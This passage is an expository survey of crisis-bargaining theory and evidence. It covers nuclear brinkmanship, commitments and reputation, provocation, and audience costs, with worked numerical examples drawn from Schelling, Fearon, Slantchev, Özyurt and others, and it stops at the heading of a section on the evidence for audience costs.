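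The two sides asked different questions, so their findings conflict less than they appear to. Sechser and Fuhrmann compared states that had nuclear weapons with states that didn't, and counted only attempts to change an opponent's behaviour. Kroenig compared larger arsenals with smaller ones, and his crises include successful defences of the status quo. His 52 observations are also only 26 pairs of rivals, each counted once from either side, so the percentages amount to 14 wins against 4. Different judgements about who won a few crises would change the result considerably.

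Neither data set tests Schelling's idea directly. Many of the threats in Sechser and Fuhrmann's data came from nuclear states that did nothing to raise the risk of nuclear war, so those cases can't show whether brinkmanship works. Powell's argument also suggests that the easiest successes are missing from the data, because the less resolute side gives way before a crisis begins whenever the balance of resolve is clear. The crises that do occur are those in which both sides thought they might win. Sechser and Fuhrmann tried to correct for this kind of selection and still found no advantage for nuclear states, but no correction can recover the cases in which a state got its way without making a threat.

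Pauly and McDermott raise another objection to Kroenig with their own version of the climbing story, in which his stronger climber tries to cut the rope before pushing the other off the cliff. The knife may not be sharp enough, and the other climber may act first when he sees the knife.

Even if Kroenig is right that superiority wins crises, it may not make the superior state safer. Powell similarly concluded that American missile defences would make a hostile state somewhat more likely to back down but, unless they were extremely effective, would also raise the risk of nuclear weapons striking the United States. That risk would rise even if nobody overrated the defences. If they halved A's losses in a war to −20, A's critical risk would rise to 10/30, or 33 per cent, and A would press harder in disputes where it would once have given way.

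### Someone still has to decide

Pauly and McDermott also object to Schelling's climbing story. A climber who slips will fall whether he wants to or not, but if aircraft collide or a weapon goes off by accident, leaders can still choose not to retaliate. Unless a machine makes the final decision, somebody has to order the launch. Pauly and McDermott therefore imagine ledges below the cliff edge, where an injured climber can decide whether to go further down or try to climb back up. If leaders were always rational, they would stop at one of the ledges, and the rival would have little to fear.

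Powell had raised a similar doubt in 1985. He argued that Schelling's threat relied on a particular irrational act, and that if the act was implausible there was "nothing to be left to chance". Pauly and McDermott reply that such acts are quite plausible because leaders are human. They think brinkmanship works because nobody can be sure what a frightened or humiliated leader will decide.

During the 1973 Arab–Israeli war, Kissinger warned that Washington would not accept Soviet troops in the conflict. Dobrynin answered that the leaders in Moscow "have become so angry, they want troops", presenting their anger as a reason to take the threat seriously. Psychologists have found that anger makes people more willing to take risks and fear makes them less so. A step that frightens one leader into conceding may therefore anger another into escalating.

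Leaders may also lose control of their own commanders. In September 1944 the head of the Royal Air Force ordered Arthur Harris to concentrate his bombers on German oil and transport. Harris went on bombing cities, and only 6 per cent of his bomb tonnage the following month fell on oil targets. A commander as willing to disregard orders, and with authority to use nuclear weapons, could start a war his government had decided against.

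Schelling has a good reply, because his idea of chance included third parties and "imperfection in the machinery of decision" as well as mechanical accidents. Pauly and McDermott take several of their categories, such as panic, false alarms and mischief, from his chapter. He could add that a decision to fire need not be irrational, since a leader who wrongly believes enemy missiles are on their way may decide reasonably on false information. In a limited war, the other side may make the dangerous choice. President Kennedy accepted this during the Berlin crisis of 1961, when he told NATO's commander that small attacks meant to show resolve might provoke an all-out Soviet strike.

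A contributor to a policy roundtable published by the security-studies forum RJISSF points out that Schelling's threat depends on a strong possibility of inadvertent war, an idea the historian Marc Trachtenberg has criticized. If statesmen rarely lose control of events, the risk of such a war is lower than Schelling thought. But a threat can work as long as leaders believe in the danger, and Trachtenberg himself found that senior American officials believed in it in October 1962.

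The critical-risk formula applies whether war would come from a faulty radar or a furious president, but it requires both sides to have some idea of how likely war is. An essay in Military Strategy Magazine claims that Schelling's theories could not accommodate uncertainty. This is unfair to a chapter in which uncertainty is the means of coercion, but it is a reasonable criticism of the formula's percentages. Nobody can measure the chance that a particular leader will panic, and Pauly and McDermott cite evidence that leaders tend to overestimate their control over events. A leader may take a step that he believes carries a 5 per cent risk of war when the true risk is 25 per cent, and so unknowingly exceed the risk he was willing to accept.

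## Stakes: what a commitment adds to the thing in dispute

The risk of war that a government will accept depends partly on its stakes, meaning everything it would lose by conceding. It can raise those stakes by making a pledge. If government A promises to hold a disputed territory and then concedes, it loses the territory and other governments become less inclined to believe its promises. Without the pledge, it would lose only the territory. The pledge therefore raises A's stakes even though the territory is worth no more than before.

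Schelling thought the United States had deliberately raised its own stakes in Formosa (now usually called Taiwan). In 1955 Congress passed a resolution on the island's defence, and the government signed an agreement with Chiang Kai-shek. In his view, these acts were aimed mainly at Beijing and Moscow and were meant to create an obligation rather than report an existing one. Once Washington had publicly bound itself, it could not abandon Formosa without an intolerable loss of prestige. He added that Congress could not do this for every small place it wanted the Soviets to leave alone, because that would "cheapen the currency".

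A government can also acquire stakes it never wanted. Schelling suspected that Washington did not really want to run risks for Quemoy and might have been happier if Chiang had lost it in 1949. But by 1958 leaving the island would have looked like a retreat under pressure, which Dulles believed the United States could not accept. Beijing kept harassing Quemoy and seemed in no hurry to let the Americans leave without embarrassment.

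### Interdependent commitments

Schelling explained such cases by arguing that a country's commitments are interdependent. The Americans were in effect telling Soviet leaders, "We have to react here, or you won't believe us when we say we'll react elsewhere." This was what he meant by "face". He cared less about whether Europeans or Asians thought Americans cowardly than about whether Soviet leaders expected the United States to do what it said. Elsewhere in *Arms and Influence* he wrote that few places were in themselves worth risking a serious war. He thought that the 30,000 American deaths in Korea had saved face for Washington and the United Nations rather than secured freedom for the South Koreans, and that this had been worth it.

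Schelling made the same point with a hypothetical example. If the Americans let the Soviets take California and then attacked them for trying to take Texas, the Soviets could complain of a broken promise, because the Americans would have effectively told them they could have Texas too by giving up California.

If this is right, no state fully controls its own stakes, because they depend on which places its rival thinks belong together. Schelling accused Western governments of helping Moscow in this way. They had long talked about China as if it were as much a part of the Soviet bloc as Siberia. Soviet leaders could therefore expect the West to see any failure to fight for China as weakness, which gave them a reason to fight for it.

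### How an added loss changes critical risk

If conceding costs A an extra loss L, its payoff from conceding is −L instead of 0, and its critical risk becomes

(10 + L) / (10 + 40).

Each unit of extra loss raises A's critical risk by two percentage points, so an extra loss of 10 doubles it from 20 to 40 per cent. At an extra loss of 40 it reaches 100 per cent, because conceding is then as bad as war.

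The extra loss can outweigh the object in dispute. In a 2016 article in the online magazine War on the Rocks, the political scientists Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo cited a 1965 American memo that gave reputation 70 per cent of the weight among the reasons for staying in Vietnam. In the same proportions, losing a territory worth 10 would bring an extra loss of about 23, and A would accept a 67 per cent risk of war to keep it.

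If only A makes a pledge, and the pledge adds a loss of 10 if it backs down, A's critical risk is 40 per cent and B's is 20 per cent. B should give way if it knows this. If B makes a matching pledge, their critical risks are equal again, but each is now willing to run twice the risk it would have accepted before.

The effect is worse in the game of chicken, where both sides choose at once. Suppose both have made the same pledge, and a side breaks it only by yielding to a rival who stands firm. If the other side stands firm with probability p, standing firm is still worth 10 − 50p, but yielding is now worth 5(1 − p) − Lp. The two are equal when p = 5/(45 − L).

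| Extra loss from conceding | Critical risk | Chance that each side stands firm | Chance of war | Expected payoff to each side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 1/9 | 1.2% | 4.4 |
| 10 | 40% | 1/7 | 2% | 2.9 |
| 20 | 60% | 1/5 | 4% | 0 |
| 30 | 80% | 1/3 | 11% | −6.7 |
| 40 | 100% | 1 | 100% | −40 |

The danger grows slowly at first, then very fast. With an extra loss of 20, each side can expect 0, the same as if it had handed over the territory before anyone pledged. With an extra loss of 30, each can expect less than 0. Each side still has a reason to pledge, because it gains if the other doesn't.

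Pledges are even more dangerous if they rule out compromise. If each side would also suffer the extra loss by sharing the territory, a loss of only 10 makes each side stand firm with probability 1/3. The chance of war is then 11 per cent instead of 2 per cent.

These figures assume that the extra loss is real. Leaders who believe it is will accept the higher risks even if they are wrong, in which case they are risking war to protect something they would not have lost.

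### Does backing down damage credibility?

Several scholars have looked for this damage in records of how leaders judged their opponents and have found little of it. Ted Hopf reported in 1994 that Soviet leaders drew no conclusions about American behaviour in Europe or East Asia from what the United States did in less important regions.

Jonathan Mercer's psychological explanation, in *Reputation and International Politics* (1996), is that people attribute an opponent's unwelcome behaviour to its character and its welcome behaviour to circumstances. When a rival backs down, its opponent welcomes this but attributes it to circumstances and doesn't count on it happening again. A rival that stands firm can acquire a reputation for resolve, meaning that others expect it to stand firm again because of its past conduct. If Mercer is right, standing firm may improve a state's reputation with its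 enemies, but backing down does that reputation little harm.

In *Calculating Credibility* (2005), Daryl Press argued that leaders judge a threat by the current balance of power and the interests at stake. He studied Nazi leaders in the 1930s and American policymakers during the Cold War, and found no evidence that either group used its opponents' record of backing down to predict what they would do. American officials, for example, kept taking Khrushchev's threats seriously after he let a deadline over Berlin pass in 1959.

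Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo (2015), in *Revisiting Reputation*, reply that Press treated reputation and interests as competing explanations, though the two are hard to separate. A government that has watched a rival back down may conclude that the rival doesn't care much about the issue. It will then talk about the rival's weak interests without mentioning that it inferred them from past conduct. They also think that critics looked for the effects of reputation too late. Past conduct should matter most when a government is deciding whether to start a crisis, because during the crisis it pays attention to new information such as troop movements.

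Their example is Argentina's invasion of the Falkland Islands in 1982. The Argentine foreign minister, Nicanor Costa Méndez, had concluded from the Suez crisis of 1956 and from Rhodesia that Britain would make a deal over colonial questions rather than fight. Once the crisis began, Argentine representatives said repeatedly that Britain did not value the islands enough to go to war. A researcher who studied only the crisis period would find many references to British interests but none to Britain's reputation.

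Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo counted challenges instead of reading what leaders said. They used records of 2,332 threats, shows of force and clashes between states from 1816 to 2001. They coded a state as having a bad reputation if it yielded in a dispute without using force, and reduced that reputation to zero over ten years. After allowing for how often each state got into disputes, they found that a state that had yielded the year before was more than twice as likely to face a new challenge as one that had not yielded for a decade. When they left out challenges from the country to which it had yielded, the increase was about 60 per cent, so other countries seem to draw conclusions too. The bad reputation did not disappear when a state changed leaders.

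The effect depended heavily on the issue. A state that had backed down over territory was more than 15 times as likely to face a new territorial challenge the following year. Backing down over something else had a far smaller and statistically insignificant effect on territorial challenges. This supports the premise that backing down makes later challenges more likely, but not the strong version of Schelling's argument, in which giving way on one issue in Asia weakens a promise about a different one in Europe.

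A doubled risk may also still be small. Suppose A normally faces a 5 per cent chance each year of a demand for something else worth 10, which it would give up. Yielding now doubles that chance in the first year, and the increase then shrinks by a tenth of its original size each year. Over the decade this adds up to 5.5 times the first year's increase, so the extra loss is 0.05 × 10 × 5.5, or about 2.8. A's critical risk rises from 20 to roughly 25 per cent. That increase justifies being somewhat firmer, but it is far too small to make war better than conceding. A superpower with dozens of distant places to defend would lose more, so Schelling's argument probably applies better to the United States than to most countries.

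*The Credibility Myth Revisited*, a blog post on a Columbia University site, dismisses the result on the grounds that Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo did not really measure reputation. They did measure what states did rather than what anyone believed about them. A government weakened by a crisis at home might both yield and attract challengers, even if no challenger considered its past. In one check they compared each pair of states only with itself over time, which removes lasting differences between pairs but not temporary weakness. The figure for territory may also partly reflect rivals returning for more of the same land. These problems cast more doubt on the size of the effect than on its existence, because the pattern held under several other measures of a bad reputation.

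More recently, scholars have asked when reputation matters and to whom. In *Redefining the Debate Over Reputation and Credibility in International Security* (2020), Robert Jervis, Yarhi-Milo and Don Casler saw a growing consensus that reputation matters and a better understanding of when it matters most. Yarhi-Milo was not a neutral judge of this debate, but the three also criticized the research. They thought scholars still knew too little about the psychology of the people who judge reputations, and had concentrated on resolve and neglected other kinds of reputation. Casler has written elsewhere that the research supports neither the "doomsayers" nor those who say there is "nothing to see here".

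A story from Livy that Schelling repeats in a footnote shows why the kind of reputation matters. Rome had declined to defend its Spanish ally Saguntum against Hannibal, who destroyed the town. When Roman envoys then asked another Spanish people, the Volciani, to join Rome against Carthage, an elder advised the envoys to look for allies where no one had heard of Saguntum. The Volciani doubted Rome's loyalty to its friends, which is different from its readiness to fight its enemies. A state that keeps fighting in one place to prove its resolve may even worry allies elsewhere, who want it to have strength left for them.

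The political scientist Joshua Byun makes a related case in a podcast from the Cato Institute, a think tank sceptical of American military commitments. He uses survey data to argue that a country can be credible without a reputation for resolve, and considers how the 2021 American withdrawal from Afghanistan affected allies' opinions.

### The red line in Syria

In August 2012 President Barack Obama said that moving or using chemical weapons in Syria's civil war would cross a red line for the United States. A year later the Syrian military killed hundreds of people near Damascus with the nerve agent sarin. Obama said he favoured a military strike but asked Congress to approve it first, and Congress looked likely to refuse. In September Russia proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons instead. Syria agreed, and the United States did not strike. By the following summer Syria had handed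 over the stockpile it had declared.

The threat had failed to deter Syria from using the weapons, but it had some success as compellence. Frank Harvey and John Mitton treat this as evidence that reputation matters. In *Fighting for Credibility*, which covers American conflicts with weaker opponents from the Gulf War of 1991 onwards, they see the same pattern of behaviour in Syria as in the earlier cases. On this reading, Syria and Russia took the threat seriously because the United States had carried out others like it. But Press's theory fits the outcome about as well, since American warships armed with cruise missiles were already in the eastern Mediterranean and Syria could do little to stop them.

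The louder argument was over whether Obama's decision not to strike had encouraged Vladimir Putin to seize Crimea in early 2014, as critics claimed. An essay in War on the Rocks disputes this kind of reasoning, arguing that the record of American compellence does not support the idea that the United States must intervene in one country to coerce another. Russia also had strong reasons to act in Crimea. A friendly president had just lost power in Kyiv, the Russian navy had a major base at Sevastopol, and no treaty obliged the United States to defend Ukraine. Russia had also invaded Georgia in 2008, when American troops were fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan and few people thought Washington was reluctant to use force.

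The case for damage is better in Syria itself, where the opponent and the issue stayed the same. International investigators concluded that the Syrian air force used sarin again in April 2017, on the town of Khan Shaykhun. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's results would lead one to expect this. But President Trump responded within days by firing 59 cruise missiles at a Syrian air base, and investigators concluded that a year later a Syrian helicopter dropped chlorine on the town of Douma. Since further attacks followed both Obama's decision not to strike and Trump's strike, it is hard to blame them on Obama's restraint alone.

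### When a threat raises the other side's stakes

The target of a threat has a reputation too. If A threatens B in public and B gives way, other governments may conclude that threats work on B. A's threat can therefore make it harder for B to concede even as it makes war look worse.

Suppose A's military preparations reduce B's payoff from war from −40 to −50. B's critical risk then falls from 20 per cent to 10/60, or about 17 per cent. But if the threat also makes conceding 10 units worse for B, its critical risk rises to 20/60, or about 33 per cent, and A has made B more willing to fight. In this crisis, one unit of added humiliation from conceding cancels five units of added harm from war.

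Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang (2021), in *Coercion and Provocation*, call this effect provocation. There are many apparent examples in history. In 1870 Otto von Bismarck edited the report of a conversation between the Prussian king and the French ambassador to make it sound insulting, and France declared war. But countries that insult and attack each other usually have a serious quarrel already, so it is hard to tell how much the insult added to it.

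Dafoe and colleagues separated the two with survey experiments in the United States. They gave people different versions of a story about a confrontation between American and Chinese military aircraft over the East China Sea. Of those who read about a deadly attack on the American military, 64 per cent were willing to use force to back up American claims, compared with 40 per cent in the control group.

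To test whether an attack had simply convinced readers that China was more dangerous than they had thought, Dafoe and colleagues told two other groups that the aircraft had been flying dangerously close together. One group read that the planes narrowly missed each other, and the other that they collided and the American pilot died. Both groups had similar beliefs about China's military strength and intentions, but those who read about the collision preferred more escalation and would accept greater economic costs. Another group read that a pilot had died on a routine patrol when his plane crashed in a storm. They were no more resolved than the control group, so a pilot's death alone did not harden attitudes.

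When Dafoe and colleagues asked people what had mattered to them, the most common concern was avoiding a conflict that would cost lives. The attack and the collision made people care more about punishing China and honouring the dead pilot, but there was only suggestive evidence that they also increased concern for America's reputation. Musgrave and Ward's surveys on tripwires had also found more evidence of a desire for revenge than of concern for reputation. The provoked public seems to be angry, whereas Schelling's argument would require it to be worried about what other governments will expect next time.

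An American died in each of these provocations, so the experiments provide little evidence about threats made only in words. For those, Dafoe and colleagues rely on history, including the near-hysterical reaction in the United States when French officials demanded bribes from American diplomats in the 1790s. They suggest that provocation may explain why governments often make coercive demands in private first. Provocation also makes a rival's resolve harder to judge. Slantchev warns in *Military Threats* that a powerful state may fail to coerce an opponent because it misjudges how much the opponent has at stake. A threat can raise that stake by provoking the opponent, so a government that judged it correctly beforehand may be wrong afterwards.

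Leaders can also raise the stakes for themselves by complaining loudly about a rival. In *Provocation, Public Opinion, and International Disputes*, Dafoe, Liu and colleagues (2022) draw on survey experiments and other evidence from China. They argue that leaders who denounce foreign provocations, whether real or exaggerated, face more public disapproval if they then fail to take tough action.

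## Audience costs: paying at home for backing down

An audience cost is the penalty a leader suffers for making a public threat and then backing down, usually imposed by the domestic public or the elite that keeps him in power. It is one source of the extra loss L in the formula for critical risk, but it falls on the leader personally, whereas a country's bad reputation may outlast him. Fearon (1994) built a formal model of a crisis around this penalty in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*. He argued that the penalty helps leaders learn whether an adversary would rather fight than settle, because a leader who is bluffing has more reason to back down before it grows.

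### Fearon's model

Fearon treated a crisis as a war of attrition, a contest that each side can win by outlasting the other. Two leaders want the same prize, and at every moment each can attack, which ends the crisis in war; quit, which gives the prize to his rival; or escalate, which in the model means letting the public confrontation continue. The longer the confrontation has continued, the higher a leader's audience costs if he quits.

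The notation here comes from Özyurt (2014), in *Audience Costs and Reputation in Crisis Bargaining*, who restates the game before changing one part of it:

- v is the value of the prize.
- w is what war would cost a leader, after allowing for anything he might win by fighting. Fearon wrote it as a negative payoff.
- ct is the audience cost a leader pays if he quits at time t, so c is the speed at which that cost grows.

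A leader who quits at time t gets −ct and his rival gets v. If either attacks before the other has quit, each gets −w and neither incurs an audience cost.

In the common crisis, v is 10 and w is 40. Suppose the audience cost of quitting grows by 8 a week for A's leader and by 4 a week for B's, and everyone knows all these numbers. After five weeks A would lose 40 by quitting, as much as in a war, and from then on it would rather fight. B reaches this point, called lock-in, only after ten weeks. A's critical risk, the highest chance of war it would accept, is 20 per cent on the first day, 52 per cent after two weeks and 100 per cent after five.

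The outcome follows by reasoning back from week five:

1. If the crisis lasts that long, A will never quit. B must then either quit, for −20, or have a war, for −40, so it quits.
2. A can foresee this. It has no reason to quit earlier, since waiting will bring it 10.
3. B can foresee that A will wait. By holding out, B would only turn a payoff of 0 into one of −20, so it concedes on the first day.

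A gets the territory and neither leader incurs any cost. B would still concede at once if A's audience cost grew by only 4.1 a week instead of 8, even though A would then reach lock-in less than two days before B. But if A's audience cost grew by 8 a week and war cost A 90, A would need more than 11 weeks to reach lock-in and would concede instead.

### Why the contest happens at all

With full information, no public crisis occurs. In Fearon's main model, each leader knows what war would cost him but knows only the range of what it might cost his rival. A leader can't convince his rival just by announcing that he would fight, because even a leader who wouldn't fight would like his rival to believe he would.

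Suppose war could cost either leader anything from 0 to 80, with every value equally likely, so that the average is still 40. A leader who means to quit eventually has to decide whether to hold on a little longer first. If his rival quits in the meantime, he wins the prize and escapes his audience cost. If not, the audience cost has grown. For A to be willing to wait, B must be quitting at a rate of

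c/(v + ct) = 8/(10 + 8t) per week,

where c is A's own rate of growth. That is 0.8 at the start and about 0.3 after two weeks. For B to be willing to wait, A has to quit at a rate of only 4/(10 + 4t), which starts at 0.4. B therefore quits faster than A, because A's rising costs would otherwise make waiting a bad gamble for A.

The contest also has a horizon, a time after which nobody quits. In this example it comes after 3.9 weeks, when quitting would cost A about 31 and B about 16. Fearon showed that the horizon divides leaders into two groups. Those for whom war would cost less than quitting at the horizon never quit, and those for whom it would cost more have all quit by then. A has a 39 per cent chance of being in the first group and B a 20 per cent chance. The possible outcomes are:

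| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| B concedes at once | 19.5% |
| B backs down during the contest | 45.3% |
| A backs down during the contest | 27.6% |
| War | 7.6% |

Waiting reveals resolve because leaders who would rather not fight gradually drop out. At the start, B thinks there is a 39 per cent chance that A will never quit. If A is still holding out after two weeks, B should raise that estimate to 70 per cent, and at the horizon B should be certain. If B also holds out, A's estimate that B will never quit rises from 20 to 63 per cent over the same two weeks.

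If neither leader has backed down by the horizon, they go to war. On the first day, each would have handed over the territory rather than face a certain war, because each would have lost something by fighting. Each held out because the other would probably back down. By the time each is sure that the other won't, backing down has become worse than war for both.

Fearon found that publicly observable differences in military power, and in how much each side cares about the issue, have no direct effect once a crisis has begun. Suppose everyone learns that B's army is weaker than they thought, so that war could cost B anything up to 160. B now concedes at once in 60 per cent of cases instead of 20. If it doesn't, the later odds are the same as before. B backs down first 56 per cent of the time, A does so 34 per cent of the time, and the rest end in war. This is because a weak state that still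 chooses a public contest probably minds war less than its weakness suggests. Once the contest has begun, the side whose audience costs grow faster is always less likely to back down.

### Tying hands and sinking costs

A leader can also signal resolve with a single step, and *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two ways to do this. Tying hands means creating a penalty that the leader suffers only if they back down, and Fearon's main example is an audience cost. Sinking costs means spending money up front, for instance to mobilize troops, that the leader can't recover whatever happens.

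In his model, a defender chooses how costly a signal to send, a challenger sees it and decides whether to challenge, and the defender then decides whether to fight. Leaders did better on average by tying their hands, even though this made war more likely once they had sent the signal.

The common crisis shows why. Suppose A holds the territory and would rather concede than fight. One rival in ten will move in whatever A does, while the others stay out if they believe that A would resist. A can make a pledge that it would lose 45 by breaking. If a rival moves in anyway, A fights, because −40 is better than −45. The pledge is therefore worth

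0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 5.

Suppose A can only sink costs. Spending money doesn't change A's choice between conceding and fighting, because the money is gone either way. It persuades a rival only if the amount is more than a leader who wouldn't fight would be willing to spend. Such a leader would gain 0.9 × 10 = 9 by deterring most rivals and conceding to the rest, so a convincing signal has to cost at least 9. That leaves a resolute leader with almost none of the territory's value, and a leader who would rather concede doesn't send the signal.

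A loses less with the pledge than with sunk costs, because it loses nothing when the pledge works. But the pledge is more dangerous, because it makes a leader who would have conceded fight instead. In this case that creates a 10 per cent chance of war, whereas with sunk costs the same leader would have lost the territory peacefully.

Fearon also found that leaders in these models never bluff. A leader who would back down if challenged either won't spend enough to send a convincing signal or ties his hands so firmly that he would no longer back down. Governments sometimes send signals and then retreat, so the result is hard to reconcile with history.

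Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, attributed part of the difficulty to earlier models that treated sinking costs and tying hands as separate signals. Mobilizing an army sinks costs because the state has to pay for it whatever happens. It also ties hands because a mobilized army is more likely to win, which gives the government less reason to avoid war. When one step does both, bluffing becomes possible in equilibrium. A stronger army on the border also makes war look worse to the rival, which may give way even if it isn't sure the other side would fight.

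Suppose that mobilization costs A 5 and improves its payoff from war, before that expense, from −40 to −25. Mobilizing alone doesn't commit A to fight, since conceding would leave it at −5 and fighting at −30. A pledge with a penalty of 30 for backing down isn't enough alone either, since conceding would leave A at −30 and fighting at −40. But if A both makes the pledge and mobilizes, conceding would leave it at −35 and fighting at −30, so it will fight. A leader whose domestic audience is fairly forgiving can therefore still commit himself if he can also mobilize.

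In *Military Threats*, Slantchev argued that military moves can reduce the risk of war compared with other means of coercion. A powerful state can use them to get more without running a greater risk of fighting. But small gestures are not enough, and he thought a rich state might have to mobilize far more force than the issue seemed to deserve. If a leader finds that this would make coercion nearly as expensive as war, they may decide to fight immediately.

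Mobilization may not be the only signal that fits Fearon's two kinds of cost poorly. Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* adds two more kinds. Installment costs are those a state must keep paying after it sends the signal, such as the upkeep of a base. Reducible costs are those it pays in advance but can partly recover later, as when a country builds bomb shelters that save lives if war comes. In Quek's experiments, all four kinds of cost made a signal more credible when they were high, but only reducible costs did so when they were low.

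### The claimed advantage of democracies

Fearon suggested that democratic leaders generally face stronger domestic audiences than authoritarian ones. Voters can remove a leader at the next election, and opposition parties and a free press have reason to remind them that he broke his word. If so, a democracy in a crisis with a dictatorship is like A, whose costs grow by 8 a week. The dictatorship is then more likely to concede at the start and, if it doesn't, more likely to back down later.

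Fearon also thought the advantage might help to keep peace between democracies. States often fall into a security dilemma, in which each arms to protect itself and so alarms the other. Two governments that can show their intentions clearly have less reason for alarm. He thought authoritarian leaders had a reason to want audience costs too, because they are useful.

This second claim is weaker than the first. In the example with private information, if audience costs grow by 4 a week on both sides, the horizon comes after 5.9 weeks and the chance of war is 8.8 per cent. Doubling both rates to 8 makes the contest run twice as fast, so the horizon comes after 3 weeks, but the chance of war is still 8.8 per cent. On this model, two democracies should have shorter crises than two dictatorships, as Fearon expected, but they are no less likely to fight once they have a dispute. Any contribution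 democracy makes to peace would have to come from something else, such as fewer disputes.

Audience costs might do that, but the theory doesn't guarantee it. A leader with a demanding audience has more to gain from a threat, because his rival is more likely to believe it, but also more to lose if the rival resists. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco, in *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War*, found that higher audience costs do have opposing effects on a state's readiness to start disputes, but on balance lead to more peace.

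An authoritarian leader may also have an audience, such as generals or party colleagues who can remove him. They may be more dangerous to him than voters, who have to wait for an election. But their anger helps him in a crisis only if foreign governments can see it, which is hard when a regime hides its internal politics. The claim about democracies therefore depends on how visible the punishment is, as well as how severe.

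### Would voters punish a sensible retreat?

Suppose A's leader has threatened war over the territory, B has called his bluff, and he concedes. He has given up something worth 10 and avoided a war that would have meant a loss of 40. It isn't obvious why the voters should punish him for a choice most of them would have made.

Fearon answered that voters would benefit from promising in advance to punish a leader who escalates and then backs down, because that promise makes his threats more believable abroad. He compared this promise to a wage contract that an employer designs for an agent. The political scientist Kenneth Schultz was not persuaded, because bluffing is sometimes the best strategy, as in poker. He wondered why rational voters would punish a leader merely because a rival had caught him bluffing.

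In *Optimal Domestic Constraints in International Crises*, Ashworth and Ramsay (2019) model how voters would want to reward or punish a leader for the outcome of a crisis. The leader can accept the existing division of some territory or start a crisis by demanding more. If he demands more, the rival offers a settlement or chooses war. Only the leader knows his chance of winning a war, and the voters commit in advance to how likely he is to keep his office after each outcome.

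The model separates two kinds of punishment that scholars often treat as one. Voters may punish a leader for settling more than they would if he had never started a crisis, or more than they would if he had fought. Only the second kind gives him a reason to fight once the crisis is under way, as in Fearon's 1994 model.

Ashworth and Ramsay found that voters should always punish a leader who starts a crisis and then settles, relative to one who leaves things alone. Suppose a leader values his office as much as the whole territory, and settling lowers his chance of staying in office by 0.2 compared with never starting the crisis. He will then start a crisis in order to settle only if he expects the settlement to add at least a fifth of the territory to his share. This discourages leaders with poor military prospects from making demands, so a rival that faces one has more reason to take it seriously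 and make a good offer.

The second punishment is not always in the voters' interest. In the model a leader accepts a share x of the territory if

x ≥ p + (the extra chance of keeping office if he fights) − (his own cost of war),

where p is his chance of winning. If p is 0.6 and his own cost of war is 0.2, he settles for 0.4. If fighting also makes him 0.1 more likely to keep his office, he demands 0.5. That helps the voters when the rival pays up and hurts them when it doesn't. Leaders also tend to suffer less from war than the people they send to fight it. Voters may therefore do better to punish a leader for fighting than for backing down, depending on how costly war would be and how much territory they already hold.

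This supports part of Fearon's intuition but also limits it. It doesn't show whether voters would keep such a promise, because voters in the model follow a fixed rule and cannot reconsider. Once a real crisis is over, punishing the leader can no longer improve its outcome. The voters are then in much the same position as a government that has threatened war over an island its rival has already taken.

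Smith (1998), in *International Crises and Domestic Politics*, gave voters a reason to remove a leader who fails to honour a commitment. In his model a leader's ability affects how a crisis turns out, so voters treat the outcome as evidence of that ability and remove him because they expect a replacement to do better. This avoids the problem of commitment, since voters need not have promised to punish him, but it works only if they see a retreat as a sign of incompetence. Tomz (2009), in *The Foundations of Domestic Audience Costs*, considers the opposite possibility, that people give a leader credit for having tried before he conceded. They might even think better of him than of a leader who gave in without a word.

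### When higher audience costs hurt

Even if voters do punish retreat, a leader may not benefit from facing a harsher audience. Fearon's result that higher audience costs always help depends on his explanation of why leaders are stubborn. In his model, a leader refuses to quit because war would cost him less than retreat, so the side with higher audience costs is more likely to be stubborn. Özyurt instead assumed that each leader has some probability, z, of never backing down, whatever the costs, perhaps because he firmly believes that domestic politicians would never ratify a concession. All other leaders are flexible and quit when it suits them.

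With this change, the side whose audience costs grow faster has the advantage only if

v/w > z/(1 − z).

In the common crisis v/w is 10/40, so A has the advantage if z is below 20 per cent, and B has it if z is above that. This threshold equals the critical risk of a state that has made no pledge, since both are v/(v + w).

If z is 10 per cent, and A's audience costs again grow by 8 a week and B's by 4, A reaches lock-in after five weeks, before either side is certain that the other is stubborn. This resembles Fearon's model, and B concedes at once with a probability of 50 per cent. If z is 30 per cent, the result is reversed. As before, B has to quit quickly for waiting to be worthwhile for A. Each day that B holds out is therefore strong evidence that it is stubborn, and after 2.9 weeks A is certain of it. A is still more than two weeks from lock-in, so a flexible A would have to quit by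 then and incur audience costs of about 23. Foreseeing this, A concedes on the first day with a probability of 35 per cent, while B never concedes that day.

A one-in-five chance that a leader cannot back down seems high for an ordinary territorial dispute. But this threshold, like critical risk, is lower the worse a war would be. In a nuclear crisis, even a slight suspicion that the other leader will never back down could therefore make a demanding audience a handicap.

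Özyurt suggests that his result may explain why democratic leaders tie their hands only some of the time. President George H. W. Bush explicitly threatened Iraq before the Gulf War, but he and President Clinton were vague about Bosnia. Britain issued serious warnings to Argentina over the Falklands in 1982, but made only very mild threats in its 1951 dispute with Iran over the Abadan oil refinery. These cases fit the idea that leaders avoid audience costs when the prize is small or the war looks bad. They also fit the simpler explanation that leaders make fewer threats when they care less.

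In Özyurt's model, audience costs can hurt a leader if they grow quickly, but high costs alone do not. If both sides' costs grow at the same speed but A's start from a higher level, A always has the advantage. If both start with a cost of 10 and A's then grows faster, A keeps its advantage as long as z is below (10 + 10)/50, or 40 per cent. A leader should therefore prefer a penalty that applies in full as soon as the threat is made to one that builds up over weeks of news coverage. This complicates the claim about democracies, because Özyurt cites a free press as an example of what makes audience costs grow faster.

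It is also uncertain whether leaders can raise these costs step by step. Özyurt suggests they might, because a leader who keeps up a hard line persuades more people to support it and so has more to lose by abandoning it. Trager and Vavreck were more doubtful in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* (2011). They pointed to Tomz's survey experiments, in which displays of force before any fighting did not increase the penalty for backing down. They concluded that models like Fearon's, in which leaders escalate by taking on greater and greater audience costs, don't represent crisis bargaining very well.

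If the first threat fixes the full penalty for backing down, a bluffer can wait another week without increasing it. Holding out for five weeks therefore shows no more resolve than holding out for a day, and a leader's rival has to judge his resolve from the threat itself, as in Fearon's 1997 model.

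## The evidence for audience costs

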